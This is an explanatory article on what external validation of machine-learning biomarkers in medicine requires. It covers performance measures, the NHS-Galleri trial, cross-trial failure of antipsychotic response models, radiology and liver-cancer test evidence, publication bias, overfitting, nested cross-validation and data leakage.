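# What external validation of machine-learning biomarkers in medicine should require

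## What is a machine-learning biomarker, and what does validating one mean?

A biomarker is something measured in or on the body that indicates a state of health, a disease or a response to treatment. Blood sugar, for example, is a biomarker for type 2 diabetes. A machine-learning biomarker has the same purpose, but it is a score that a trained algorithm computes from patient data such as a tissue slide, a scan, a blood profile or a health record. Many of these scores perform well in the patients whose data developers used to build them but worse in other patients. Doctors and regulators therefore want evidence from new patients before they rely on a score, and gathering that evidence is called validation.

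### From a measured substance to a computed score

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish a shared glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016). It defines a biomarker as "a defined characteristic that is measured as an indicator" of normal biology, disease processes, or the body's response to an exposure or treatment. The characteristic may be a molecule, a microscopic tissue feature, an image feature or a bodily function. The glossary distinguishes biomarkers from clinical outcomes, which are how a patient feels, functions or survives.

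The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group also says a description of a biomarker should include its name, its source in the body, the biological reason to expect a link with the disease, and the method and units of measurement. One of its examples is kidney injury molecule 1, a protein in urine whose level rises when a drug damages the kidney's tubules. Laboratories measure it in picograms per millilitre. One laboratory can check another's result by measuring the same protein with a different method.

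An algorithm's output fits this description less well. Galleri, a blood test from the US company GRAIL, screens for many cancers at once. It reads methylation, a chemical marking on the fragments of DNA that cells shed into the blood, because tumours and healthy tissues differ in their methylation patterns. *Analytical validation of a multi-cancer early detection test with cancer signal origin* (Alexander, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine-learning classifier that analyses more than 100,000 genomic targets covering over a million methylation sites. The laboratory then reports whether the test detected a "cancer signal" and, if so, up to two likely organs of origin, according to *A multi-cancer early detection blood test using machine learning detects early-stage cancers* (2024). A second laboratory cannot look for this signal as a molecule, because it exists only as the output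 of one particular process of sample handling, sequencing and software, and a change to any step can change the result.

Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond One-Time Validation*, draw the same contrast. Conventional biomarkers typically capture one biochemical or physical quantity, whereas AI-based devices often combine several of those measurements, which makes it harder to confirm that a result will hold elsewhere. A combined score can also reflect something other than the patient's biology. Hellmeier and colleagues discuss a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose inputs seem to have included orders for antimicrobial drugs. A doctor who orders such a drug already suspects an infection, so the score partly reflected the doctor's judgement.

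Specialists disagree on whether every such score is a biomarker. Ngwu argues in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* that a risk score is a model's estimate and not automatically a biomarker. Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues take a wider view in *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, a consensus document of the European Society for Medical Oncology. They hold that a pattern in a slide, a scan or a genome can be a biomarker, and they class AI-based biomarkers by whether the algorithm measures a known marker or finds a new one. The wider usage is more practical, because the evidence a score needs depends on how people use it and hardly at all on its name.

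### How developers build and test a score

Developers start with a development cohort, a group of patients whose diagnosis or outcome they already know. They fit the model's parameters on one part of it, the training data. On a second part, the tuning data, they compare versions of the model and choose the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. Computer scientists often call the tuning data the "validation set", which is misleading in medicine because tuning does not validate the model. Developers use the test data for a final measurement, after they have made all their choices about the model. If they look at the test result and then adjust the model, the test data have become tuning data, and the measured performance will probably be too good.

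For this reason, a sound validation needs a locked model, meaning that the developers fixed its inputs, processing steps, parameters and cut-offs before anyone opened the test data. The cut-off is easy to overlook. If a hospital keeps the algorithm but picks a new cut-off using its own patients, it is using a different test, and the sensitivity measured at the old cut-off no longer applies.

Internal validation means testing on patients from the same source as the development cohort. Developers can hold back a share of the patients for testing. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (2026) summarises an early Galleri study in which researchers divided 6,689 participants, 2,482 with cancer and 4,207 without, into a training set and a validation set. Developers can also use cross-validation, in which they split the cohort into, for example, five parts, train on four, test on the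 fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Both methods can reveal that a model has memorised its training patients, but not that it depends on the practices of one hospital or the settings of one scanner, because the held-back patients' data come from that same hospital or scanner.

External validation means testing the unchanged model on patients from another place, period or setting who played no part in building it.

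### Diagnostic, prognostic and treatment-predictive claims

A diagnostic biomarker detects or confirms a disease. Ngwu's example is an algorithm that reads a standard electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and flags patients whose heart may be pumping too weakly. A flag should prompt an ultrasound scan of the heart; on its own, it does not establish a diagnosis of heart failure or justify starting treatment.

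A prognostic biomarker indicates the likely course of a disease in people who already have it. One example is an algorithm's estimate of the risk of cancer recurrence, based on a stained tumour slide.

A treatment-predictive biomarker indicates who will benefit more or less from a particular treatment. The BEST glossary calls this a "predictive biomarker", a term that is easy to misread because machine-learning researchers call almost any model predictive. A conventional example is the BRAF V600E mutation, which identifies patients with melanoma, a skin cancer, for treatment with the drug vemurafenib. The ArteraAI prostate test is a machine-learning example.

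Researchers can easily mistake a prognostic biomarker for a treatment-predictive one when everyone in a study receives the new drug. Suppose that 60% of marker-positive patients and 40% of marker-negative patients are alive after five years. If survival on the standard drug is also 60% and 40%, the new drug hasn't improved survival in either group, and the marker is only prognostic. Researchers can also miss a predictive marker because survival on the new drug is the same in both groups, say 60%. If survival on the standard drug is 40% in marker-positive patients and 60% in marker-negative patients, the marker is predictive, because only the marker-positive group benefits from the new drug.

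As the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group explains, studies in which everyone receives the same therapy generally cannot separate the two claims. Researchers usually need to compare a treatment with a control in patients with and without the marker. Vemurafenib was an exception. Early evidence that it would not work without the mutation was so strong that the definitive trials enrolled only patients who had it. Even a treatment-predictive marker may not help doctors choose a treatment. If a drug prolongs life in both groups by different amounts, doctors will normally give it to both unless its side effects or costs outweigh the smaller gain.

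### The basic measures of performance

The following invented table shows the results of a diagnostic score in 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Score negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A patient who tests positive usually wants to know the chance of having the disease, which is the positive predictive value, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Most positive results in the table are false positives, even though the sensitivity and specificity are respectable.

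All of these figures depend on the cut-off. A lower cut-off would catch more of the 20 missed patients but add to the 90 false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) does not require a cut-off. Pairing each of the 100 patients who have the disease with each of the 900 who do not gives 90,000 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the disease has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

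The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every patient's predicted risk would not change it. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, which the AUC does not measure. If predictions are well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease. If the model had given the 170 positive patients an average risk of 80%, we would expect 136 cases among them, but the table shows 80. The model would therefore overstate their risk, even though it ranks patients well.

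A different sample of patients would have given somewhat different numbers. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. For the sensitivity of 80%, the range is roughly 71% to 87%. If the study had included only 10 patients with the disease and detected 8, the range would be about 49% to 94%. The width of the range depends on how many patients have the disease, and a cohort of 1,000 can contain very few.

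A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from "no effect" as the observed one if there were no effect. A small p-value means chance alone is a poor explanation for the result. It is not the probability that the finding is false, and it does not measure usefulness. In a large enough cohort, an AUC of 0.52 can have a tiny p-value and still be almost useless to a doctor.

### Analytical validation, clinical validation and clinical utility

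Analytical validation means checking whether the test measures accurately and repeatably under a specified protocol. For a score from tissue slides, that includes checking whether two scanners give the same slide the same score. Clinical validation means checking whether the score identifies or predicts the disease or outcome as claimed. Clinical utility is whether using the score benefits patients. The BEST definition of utility is fairly broad, since it includes either a net improvement in health or useful information about diagnosis, treatment, management or prevention. For a test that will send healthy people for further investigation, it is safer to use a stricter definition, which requires that using the score leads to better decisions or outcomes than not using it.

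Researchers have examined Galleri on all three questions. On the analytical question, Alexander and colleagues, who worked for GRAIL, measured the smallest amount of tumour DNA that the test detects with 95% probability. Their lowest limit was 0.07%, expressed as the expected share of DNA fragments carrying a tumour's variant.

Clinical evidence in the intended users comes from NHS-Galleri, a randomised trial in England's National Health Service. In *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) analysed 197,146 test results from three annual rounds of screening. Of 1,801 positive results, 937 proved to be cancer, a positive predictive value of 52.0%. Only about 1.5% of all tests came from people diagnosed with cancer within the follow-up window, so a positive result greatly raised the probability of cancer. Specificity was 99.55%. Sensitivity was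 modest, at 30.7%, and ranged from 88.9% for liver and bile duct cancers to 2.5% for melanoma. The test result is therefore strongly linked to the disease, although a negative result offers little reassurance.

The trial's main purpose was to test utility. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, randomised 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 either to have their blood tested, in addition to usual care, or to have it stored. If early detection worked as hoped, fewer people in the tested group should have been diagnosed with advanced (stage III or IV) cancer. The planners had projected a fall of about 20% across 12 cancer types chosen in advance. There were 706 such diagnoses in the tested group and 688 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.14. The p-value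 was 0.63, meaning that if the test had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about 63% of such trials. The interval is more informative than the p-value because it excludes a reduction anywhere near 20% over the period studied.

The tested group had fewer stage IV cancers (341 against 394) but more stage III cancers (360 against 287). Sasieni and colleagues suggest that some tumours were found at stage III that would otherwise have been found at stage IV, so the test could find cancers earlier without reducing the combined count of late-stage cancers. The tested group also had more early cancers, but the analysis cannot yet distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The stage IV result is encouraging but weak evidence, because its interval reaches 1.00 and the trial's statistical plan ruled out formal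 tests of the other comparisons once the main one failed.

Follow-up continues, with analyses of cancer deaths planned for three and six years after the last visit, so the trial has neither proved nor disproved the test's utility. GRAIL funded the trial and shared responsibility for its design and analysis, which if anything makes the unfavourable main result more credible. An accompanying editorial gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test was ready for population-wide screening, as quoted by Levin-Scherz (2026) in *Grail multicancer early detection test*.

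### Why validity depends on the intended use

Suppose doctors use the score in the table to screen people of whom 10 in 1,000 have the disease, rather than the 100 in 1,000 at the original clinic. Sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% and 90%. Among 1,000 people, the score now finds 8 of the 10 cases and raises 99 false alarms, so the positive predictive value falls from 47% to about 7% even though the algorithm is unchanged. Ngwu writes that a threshold that suits patients already referred to a heart specialist may, in general practice, create demand for more ultrasound scans than the service can carry out.

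Sensitivity can also vary. *Early detection of multiple cancers*, a 2026 review, reports that Galleri had a sensitivity of 51.5% and a specificity of 99.5% in an earlier independent cohort. In NHS-Galleri, the specificity was almost identical but the sensitivity was 30.7%. A likely reason is that the earlier research compared people known to have cancer with people without it, whereas the trial's English volunteers were not suspected of having cancer when they gave blood. Sensitivity also changed during the trial, from 37.2% in the first round, when undiagnosed cancers had been accumulating for years, to about 27% in each of the next two.

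The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group ties validation to a specific intended purpose and warns that evidence sufficient for one purpose may not be sufficient for another. The purpose also affects which errors are acceptable. Screening healthy people calls for high specificity because false alarms lead to needless procedures, but missing a treatable disease in a high-risk patient may be worse than a false alarm. A claim that a machine-learning biomarker is valid therefore has to specify the algorithm, the patients, the setting, the time of use and the decision the biomarker informs.

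## How well do these biomarkers perform in cohorts they have not seen?

Most machine-learning biomarkers lose some accuracy when researchers test them on new patients. Reported losses range from almost none to nearly all of a model's predictive ability, and nobody has tested many of the published models this way. One of the cleanest measurements comes from psychiatry, where a single team had data from five similar clinical trials and could test each model in all of them.

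### Five trials of antipsychotic drugs

Antipsychotic drugs help some people with schizophrenia much more than others. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tried to predict who would improve, using data from five international trials funded by the drug company Janssen. Each trial randomly assigned patients to an antipsychotic or a placebo and rated their symptoms on the same scale at the start and after four weeks. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. Of the 1,962 people enrolled across 194 sites, the analysis included the 1,513 who had both ratings.

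For each trial, the team built a model to predict whether a patient would meet standard criteria for remission at week four. It used 217 predictors, which covered demographic details, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, ratings of abnormal movements, blood and urine tests, and the treatment received. Some of the 217 were terms that allowed a predictor to count differently on the drug and on placebo. With so many predictors and at most a few hundred patients per trial, ordinary regression would fit many chance patterns. Chekroud and colleagues therefore used the elastic net, a form of regression that chooses the predictors' weights (β) by minimising

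prediction error + λ × [α × Σ|β| + (1 − α)/2 × Σβ²].

A larger λ shrinks all the weights more strongly towards zero. The setting α determines how far the method drops predictors altogether instead of only shrinking their weights. The team tried 400 combinations of λ and α in repeated ten-fold cross-validation and kept the best.

The models were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Only 34% of the patients reached remission, so a model that predicted "no remission" for everybody would have been right 66% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5, the same as guessing. The last column of the table shows the number of results that beat chance after correction for 35 comparisons.

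| Patients used for the test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Tests above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients who trained the model | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-back patients in the same trial (cross-validation) | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in each of the other trials | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

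On average, the models' balanced accuracy was 0.22 above chance on their training patients, 0.10 above in cross-validation and 0.04 above in other trials. More than half of the apparent skill was therefore overfitting, which cross-validation within the same trial had already exposed. Most of the rest disappeared in the new trials. The abstract describes performance there as "no better than chance", which is slightly too strong, because 5 of the 25 tests on other trials did beat chance. But a balanced accuracy of 0.54 is of no practical use to a psychiatrist. The cross-validated figure was already poor, at 0.60, so the drop in other trials shows a weak biomarker getting weaker rather than a strong one failing.

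The result does not seem to depend on the team's particular choices. They registered their plan in 2016, before receiving the data, and got the same pattern with three other definitions of improvement and with random forests, which can pick up complicated interactions between predictors. A badly placed cut-off could have caused part of the loss, since remission rates ran from 24% in older adults to 47% in first-episode patients. It cannot be the whole cause, because the pattern also appeared when the team predicted the percentage change in symptoms, which requires no cut-off.

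Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the models' poor transfer between trials. The patients may have differed too much, because the diagnosis of schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. However, the models transferred poorly even between the most similar trials. The trials may also have lacked the right data, or enough of it. For example, they did not record patients' social circumstances, which have predicted outcomes in earlier research on first-episode psychosis. Finally, outcomes may depend on details of recruitment and treatment that are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on one trial cannot learn their effect. Pooling four trials should have helped with this, but it provides only four examples of such differences.

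Of these, the lack of informative data looks like the largest problem. Patients and procedures were most alike within a single trial, and even there the models reached only 0.60.

The study's predictors were mostly ratings and routine laboratory tests, and its outcome was a future change in symptoms, which stress, drug use or homelessness can also affect. Detecting a tumour on a slide is easier because the tumour is already there. The figure of 0.54 therefore can't be used to predict how well biomarkers based on pathology, imaging or blood tests will perform. The warning about cross-validation does apply to them, because even in large, carefully run trials with many sites each, a result above chance in cross-validation was a poor guide to performance in the next trial. Chekroud said that models built on small samples had generated more enthusiasm than they deserved, according to PsychiatryOnline's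 *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024).

### Smaller average losses in radiology

Radiologists began counting external validations earlier, and their results look better. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images. More than 80% did worse on external data, and 24% fell by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Judge and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 535 studies from 2015 to 2019. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance was 6% lower on external data on average, with a range from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

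The two reviews roughly agree, although one reports that more than 80% of algorithms did worse and the other reports an average fall of 6%. In the review by Kelly and colleagues, 60 of the 77 studies reported a fall of 10% or less, and the other 17 (22%) reported a larger one. That 22% is close to the 24% that Yu and colleagues found. Because performance fell slightly for most algorithms but substantially for roughly a quarter, a hospital can learn very little from the average about the one algorithm it is thinking of buying.

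The contrast with the antipsychotic trials has several causes, one of which is that the antipsychotic models performed worse to begin with. Their balanced accuracy fell from 0.60 in cross-validation to 0.54 in other trials. That six-point drop is about the size of the average loss in radiology, though the comparison is rough because the measures differ. The median AUC in the radiology studies was about 0.90, and a model that falls from 0.90 to 0.84 is still good at its task, but one that falls from 0.60 to 0.54 is only slightly better than chance.

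The tasks also differed. In 39% of the studies Kelly and colleagues reviewed, the algorithm's main task was to outline an organ or a lesion on the image, and only 27 of the 535 were primarily about prediction. A 6% loss of performance in outlining a kidney is weak evidence of how well a score for cancer recurrence would perform in a new cohort.

Chekroud and colleagues also reported results for every possible pairing of their trials, good or bad, while Kelly and colleagues could collect only the radiology results that other researchers had decided to publish. Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias because nearly all of those results were high, both internally and externally. The studies they reviewed are now at least seven years old, so the 6% is best read as a historical figure for an early generation of image algorithms.

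### Recent reviews of Parkinson's disease and mental health

External testing was still rare in a much more recent group of studies. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) covers 264 studies, nearly all of which used machine learning to tell people with Parkinson's disease from people without it, based on data such as voice recordings, handwriting, walking patterns, brain scans and blood. The median accuracy was 95.3%. Specialists, whose diagnoses supplied the labels, are right only about 80–84% of the time in the clinic, according to research the paper cites. The models probably scored higher because the studies set an easier task. Almost all of them compared people who already had a diagnosis with a comparison group. The studies were also small, with a median of 105 participants where the number was clear.

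Only 20 of the 264 studies (7.6%) tested the model on a different cohort, site or dataset. The reviewers' search left 2,046 papers that looked relevant, too many to read in full, so for each type of data they took the 50 with the most citations per year, or all of them if there were fewer. The 7.6% therefore describes prominent papers rather than the whole field. Prominent papers could be more rigorous than the rest, or they could just have more striking results. The reviewers checked the abstracts of the papers they had left out and found phrases about external validation in 2.5% of them, against 2.7% of the selected ones. That is mildly reassuring, but the check was crude, because the same phrases identified only 5 of the 20 studies that had validated externally.

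Pinto Neto and Pinho judged 98.1% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in design or analysis could have distorted the results. Their rules counted any study without an external test as high risk. When they left this rule out, the share fell to 81.4%, and when they also left out their rule on sample size, it fell to 45.1%. The sample-size rule involved some judgement, since the reviewers themselves chose the threshold of 500 participants for the most complex models. The evidence supports the conclusion that nearly all the studies lacked an external test and most were too small for the models they fitted, but not that 98% were badly done.

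The size of the accuracy loss is even less certain. Of the 20 externally validated studies, only ten reported comparable internal and external results. Performance fell in eight and rose in two. One model that read electrical recordings of the brain went from 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy on external data. At the other extreme, a model for brain scans lost 29 percentage points on scans from another dataset. A model based on blood or other body fluids fell from an AUC of 0.83 to 0.72 in patients from the University of Pennsylvania, and a voice model fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on a different collection of recordings. These ten studies cannot establish a typical loss, because they are few and their authors chose whether to report both results. They do show that performance can rise or fall on external data after a nearly perfect internal result.

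*Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* (Caragață, Hnatiuc and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 studies of wearable sensors and similar devices. Only 23% reported validation in an independent cohort, and 67% had fewer than 100 participants. The validation rate is about three times that found in Parkinson's research, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the two teams selected papers differently and may not have meant the same thing by an independent cohort.

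### Blood tests for liver cancer

Some biomarkers have kept working in quite different populations. One of the better examples is DELFI, a blood test from Johns Hopkins University. It uses a machine-learning classifier to analyse the pattern of millions of DNA fragments circulating in the blood and predict whether a person has cancer.

The archive entry *Whole genome sequencing of patients with or at risk for HCC* summarises an earlier study of 724 people from the United States, the European Union and Hong Kong. Some had hepatocellular carcinoma (HCC), the most common liver cancer, and the others were at average or high risk of it. For average-risk people, the test had a sensitivity of 88% at a specificity of 98%. For high-risk people, sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 80%, so one in five of those without cancer would have had a false alarm. The researchers report validating these results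 in an independent population.

The AUC depended heavily on the comparison group. According to the US National Cancer Institute, it was 0.98 for distinguishing liver-cancer patients from people without liver disease, and 0.90 for distinguishing them from people with liver disease. Doctors mostly want such a test for monitoring patients with liver disease, so 0.90 is the more relevant figure.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI Blood Assay Detects Liver Cancer Across Diverse International Populations* (2026) reports that the Johns Hopkins researchers tried the approach that year on 377 people from Guatemala and Romania. This was a demanding validation because the two groups had different risk factors. Most of the Romanian participants had liver disease from viral hepatitis or alcohol. The Guatemalans mainly had metabolic liver disease, obesity and diabetes, and many had been in contact with aflatoxin,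 a natural toxin that can cause liver cancer. The test detected cancer consistently in both groups, which suggests that it had not merely learned the signs of viral hepatitis. Combined with alpha-fetoprotein (AFP), a protein that doctors already use as a liver-cancer marker, and simple risk factors such as age and sex, it was also more sensitive than existing blood testing.

This is good evidence that the signal does not depend on one cause of liver disease, but its strength is hard to judge because the announcement gives no AUC, sensitivity or specificity for either country. Performance could differ considerably between the two countries and still be described as "consistently" good. It is also unclear whether all 377 participants were independent of the classifier's development. Johns Hopkins Medicine describes the work as validating "a previously developed liver cancer classifier", whereas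 The ASCO Post's *AI-Based cfDNA Fragmentome Classifier May Improve Detection of HCC* reports that the researchers developed and locked a classifier during the study. If they used some of these participants to build it, the test on those participants was not external. Several of the researchers founded or advise Delfi Diagnostics, which is developing the technology commercially and helped to fund the work.

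Liver disease is another complication. *Liquid biopsy, multi-cancer early detection, and artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, cautions that cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) and inflammation also release DNA into the blood and may confound the signal. Adleff, Annapragada and colleagues (2026) support this concern in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, where they use the same kind of data to detect cirrhosis. The timing of the blood sample also matters. Lian, Lu and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tried fragment-based tests on blood taken before a cancer diagnosis. They evaluated their own model on 270 such samples from a population study, which is much closer to how doctors would use the test. The Johns Hopkins team plans a prospective validation of its model but has not yet done it.

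Oncoguard Liver, a test for liver cancer, combines several DNA markers with proteins in the blood. In *HCC Blood Test Score Tracks Tumor Size, Not Liver Disease Severity*, John (2026) reports that in data from the ALTUS study, the test's score rose with the size of the tumour but barely changed with the cause or severity of the underlying liver disease. The score's stability across liver diseases should help the test transfer between clinics with different patients, but its dependence on tumour size suggests that small, curable tumours will be the hardest to find.

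ASAP is a much simpler score that combines age, sex and two blood proteins, AFP and PIVKA-II. Kulkarni (2026), in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of AFP, PIVKA-II, and the ASAP Score*, tested it on 1,305 people at a hospital in Hyderabad, India. The score's ranking of patients was still useful, separating those with and without cancer better than either protein alone. At the standard cut-off, however, sensitivity was 82% and specificity only 56%, so a hospital using that cut-off would have raised false alarms for nearly half of the people without cancer. Kulkarni concluded that Indian patients need a higher cut-off.

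### How selection distorts the record

Researchers do not publish every test they run. Suppose 20 teams test their models externally, and ten models lose 4 percentage points of accuracy while the other ten lose 20. The true average loss is 12 points. If all ten teams with small losses publish but only three with large losses do, a reviewer will calculate an average of about 8. Nobody knows how many disappointing results are missing from the real literature. Pinto Neto and Pinho found a weak tendency for smaller studies to report higher accuracy. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but so would overoptimistic cross-validation in small samples.

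Researchers also choose where to test. A team can pick a cohort from a hospital with the same scanners, or one in which the patients are very ill and the controls are perfectly healthy. Often it uses whatever data are publicly available. Kelly and colleagues counted 169 radiology studies with external validation, of which 60 used public data. The most convenient choice is to split a single study. *Revolution of Circulating Tumor DNA*, a review, describes a DELFI test for lung cancer that had a sensitivity of 84% in both the training and validation sets, with specificities of 50% and 53%, respectively. Both sets came from the same group of 958 participants, so the similar results are less impressive than they look. Yu and colleagues advise particular caution when a model does better externally than internally, since the reason may be leakage or an unrepresentative test set.

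Selection can also make biomarkers look worse than they are. A failure is most newsworthy when the product is already in wide use, as with the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial hospital warning score. A hospital that finds a tool working as advertised has little reason to publish the result. Critics, like developers, can also choose a test cohort that suits their case. A poor result in teenagers for a score meant for adults shows a limit on where doctors may use it, but does not refute the claim about adults. Some of the 20 pairings in the antipsychotic study had this kind of mismatch, although the pairings between adult trials did little better.

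A small test cohort can make a model look better or worse than it is. Pinto Neto and Pinho mention external test sets of 42 and 73 brain scans. A model that classifies 38 of 42 scans correctly has an accuracy of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 96%. A cohort that small could easily hide a real loss of six percentage points or suggest one that does not exist. If researchers then publish favorable results more readily, many models in the literature will appear to transfer well only by chance.

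The antipsychotic study avoided most of these problems because the team set its plan in advance and reported every pairing. It could do so because Janssen had shared patient-level data from all five trials through a data-sharing project at Yale University. Few developers of blood or imaging biomarkers have access to five comparable cohorts, and those who do are free to report only the cohorts with the best results unless they named every cohort beforehand.

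## Why does a biomarker look better in the data that produced it?

Part of the accuracy that a biomarker loses in a new cohort existed only in the data that produced it. In the antipsychotic trials that Chekroud and colleagues analysed, the models lost more than half of their apparent skill when tested on held-back patients from the same trial. A model can overfit, which means it learns chance patterns in its training patients, or it can be affected by leakage, which means it receives information during development that it would not have in real use. Careful internal validation exposes overfitting and prevents many kinds of leakage, but it cannot remove a distortion that affects the whole dataset.

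### Many measurements and few patients

A laboratory can measure thousands of genes, proteins or bacteria in one sample, while a study may include only a few dozen patients. Suppose a team takes 2,000 measurements from each of ten patients, five with cancer and five without, and each measurement is equally likely to be "high" or "low" at random. The chance that a measurement is high in all five cancer patients and low in the other five is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. About two of the 2,000 measurements will therefore show this pattern by chance, and about two more will show the reverse. The team would find about four markers that separate the two groups perfectly, but none would predict a new patient's diagnosis better than a coin toss.

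Models that combine measurements overfit even more easily. When there are more measurements than patients, a weighted sum of them can almost always reproduce the diagnoses exactly, whatever the diagnoses are. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, describe the usual pattern in gene-activity studies, which then had 10 to 100 tissue samples and thousands of genes. As researchers add genes to a prediction rule, its error on the training samples keeps falling, but its error on new samples eventually rises because many of the added genes contribute only noise. Researchers therefore try to select a small set of useful genes, and many have made mistakes in doing so.

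### High accuracy from pure noise

The classic mistake is to choose the genes before cross-validating:

1. Take all the patients and rank the genes by how well they separate the diagnoses.
2. Keep the best few genes and discard the rest.
3. Cross-validate a model on the remaining genes, holding back one patient at a time.

The held-back patient's diagnosis helped to choose the genes in step 1, so step 3 is not a fair test. A gene whose level happened to match that patient's diagnosis was more likely to be chosen.

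Ambroise and McLachlan measured the bias from gene selection on data with no signal. They took 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue, with the activity of 2,000 genes in each. They shuffled the tumour and normal labels at random 20 times, so that no gene could have a real connection with them. On each shuffled set they trained a support vector machine, a classifier based on the boundary that best separates two groups, and eliminated the least useful genes step by step. When they cross-validated only after selecting the genes, the average estimated error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the selection inside every round of cross-validation, the estimated error rose to between 40% and 45%, close to the 46% expected from guessing at random in the same 40-to-22 proportion.

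With the true labels, the distortion was smaller. For a different classifier on the colon data, the lowest uncorrected error was 6.5%, with three genes, whereas the corrected error was about 15% with eight or more genes. For 72 samples from two types of leukaemia, the uncorrected error was zero and the corrected error was about 5%. Both datasets contained a real signal, which the mistake exaggerated. The mistake does most harm when the signal is weak or absent, because it can make a useless biomarker look excellent.

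Researchers continued to select features using the training and test data together. Princeton University's running list of such errors, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, includes a 2022 review that found this one in 23 of 41 genomics papers.

### Nested cross-validation

To avoid the mistake, developers have to repeat every step that learns from the data within each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training patients. If they also want to tune the model's settings, they need a second cross-validation inside the first, which is why statisticians call the procedure nested. With five outer and three inner groups, it runs as follows:

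1. Divide the patients into five groups, keeping all data from one patient together.
2. Set one group aside as the test group.
3. Divide the patients in the other four groups into three inner groups. For each candidate setting, carry out the preprocessing, feature selection and fitting on two inner groups, measure performance on the third, and rotate until each inner group has served once. Keep the setting with the best average.
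4. With that setting, repeat the preprocessing, feature selection and fitting on all the patients in the four groups.
5. Apply the resulting model, unchanged, to the test group and record its predictions.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until every group has been the test group once, then calculate the AUC or another measure from the recorded predictions.

To obtain the final model, the developers run steps 3 and 4 once more on all the patients. No patients are left to test that model on, so they use the figure from step 6 as its estimated performance. That figure describes the whole procedure for building a model, because each round may select different features. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that, with thousands of genes available, the lists from different rounds will generally share a few genes at most. A procedure can predict well even if its lists are unstable, but unstable lists are a poor basis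 for claiming that a particular gene matters in the disease.

### Other routes of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the predictors and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. They distinguish eight types in three families:

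- Training and test data lack a clean separation. Researchers may have no test set at all, preprocess both sets together, select features on both, or leave duplicate records in both.
- The model uses predictors that it should not have.
- The test set does not represent the patients the claim is about. It may contain data older than the training data, depend on the training data, or be a biased sample.

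Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields, and by May 2024 the Princeton list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals do not measure how common leakage is, because they come from reviews that had already found errors. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, since most of those reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code.

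The same patient can end up in both the training and the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that used tissue slides to predict gene mutations and included different observations of the same patient in both sets. A model can then score well by matching features peculiar to one person's tissue, although the study's claim was about new patients. Developers can prevent this by splitting the data by patient rather than by image.

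Preprocessing can also leak information from the test set into training. If a disease is rare in a dataset, developers sometimes balance the groups by copying the records of patients who have it, or by generating artificial records from them. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of one patient's record can end up in both the training and test sets. Filling in missing values with the average of the whole dataset is a milder version of the same error. A useful check is whether the software could process one new patient without recalculating anything from the test patients.

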